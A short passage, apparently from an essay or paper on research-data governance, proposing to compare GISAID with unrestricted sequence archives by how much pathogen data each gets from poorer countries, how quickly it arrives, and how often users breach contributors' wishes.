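
Pathogen data may offer a better-controlled comparison than any of these. Laboratories can send a sequence to GISAID, which registers users and sets conditions on use, or to archives that do neither. Researchers could compare how much data each receives from poorer countries, how soon after sampling it arrives, and how often users go against contributors' wishes. Any differences would still reflect which laboratories choose which database, but the comparison would draw on thousands of decisions about the same kind of resource.
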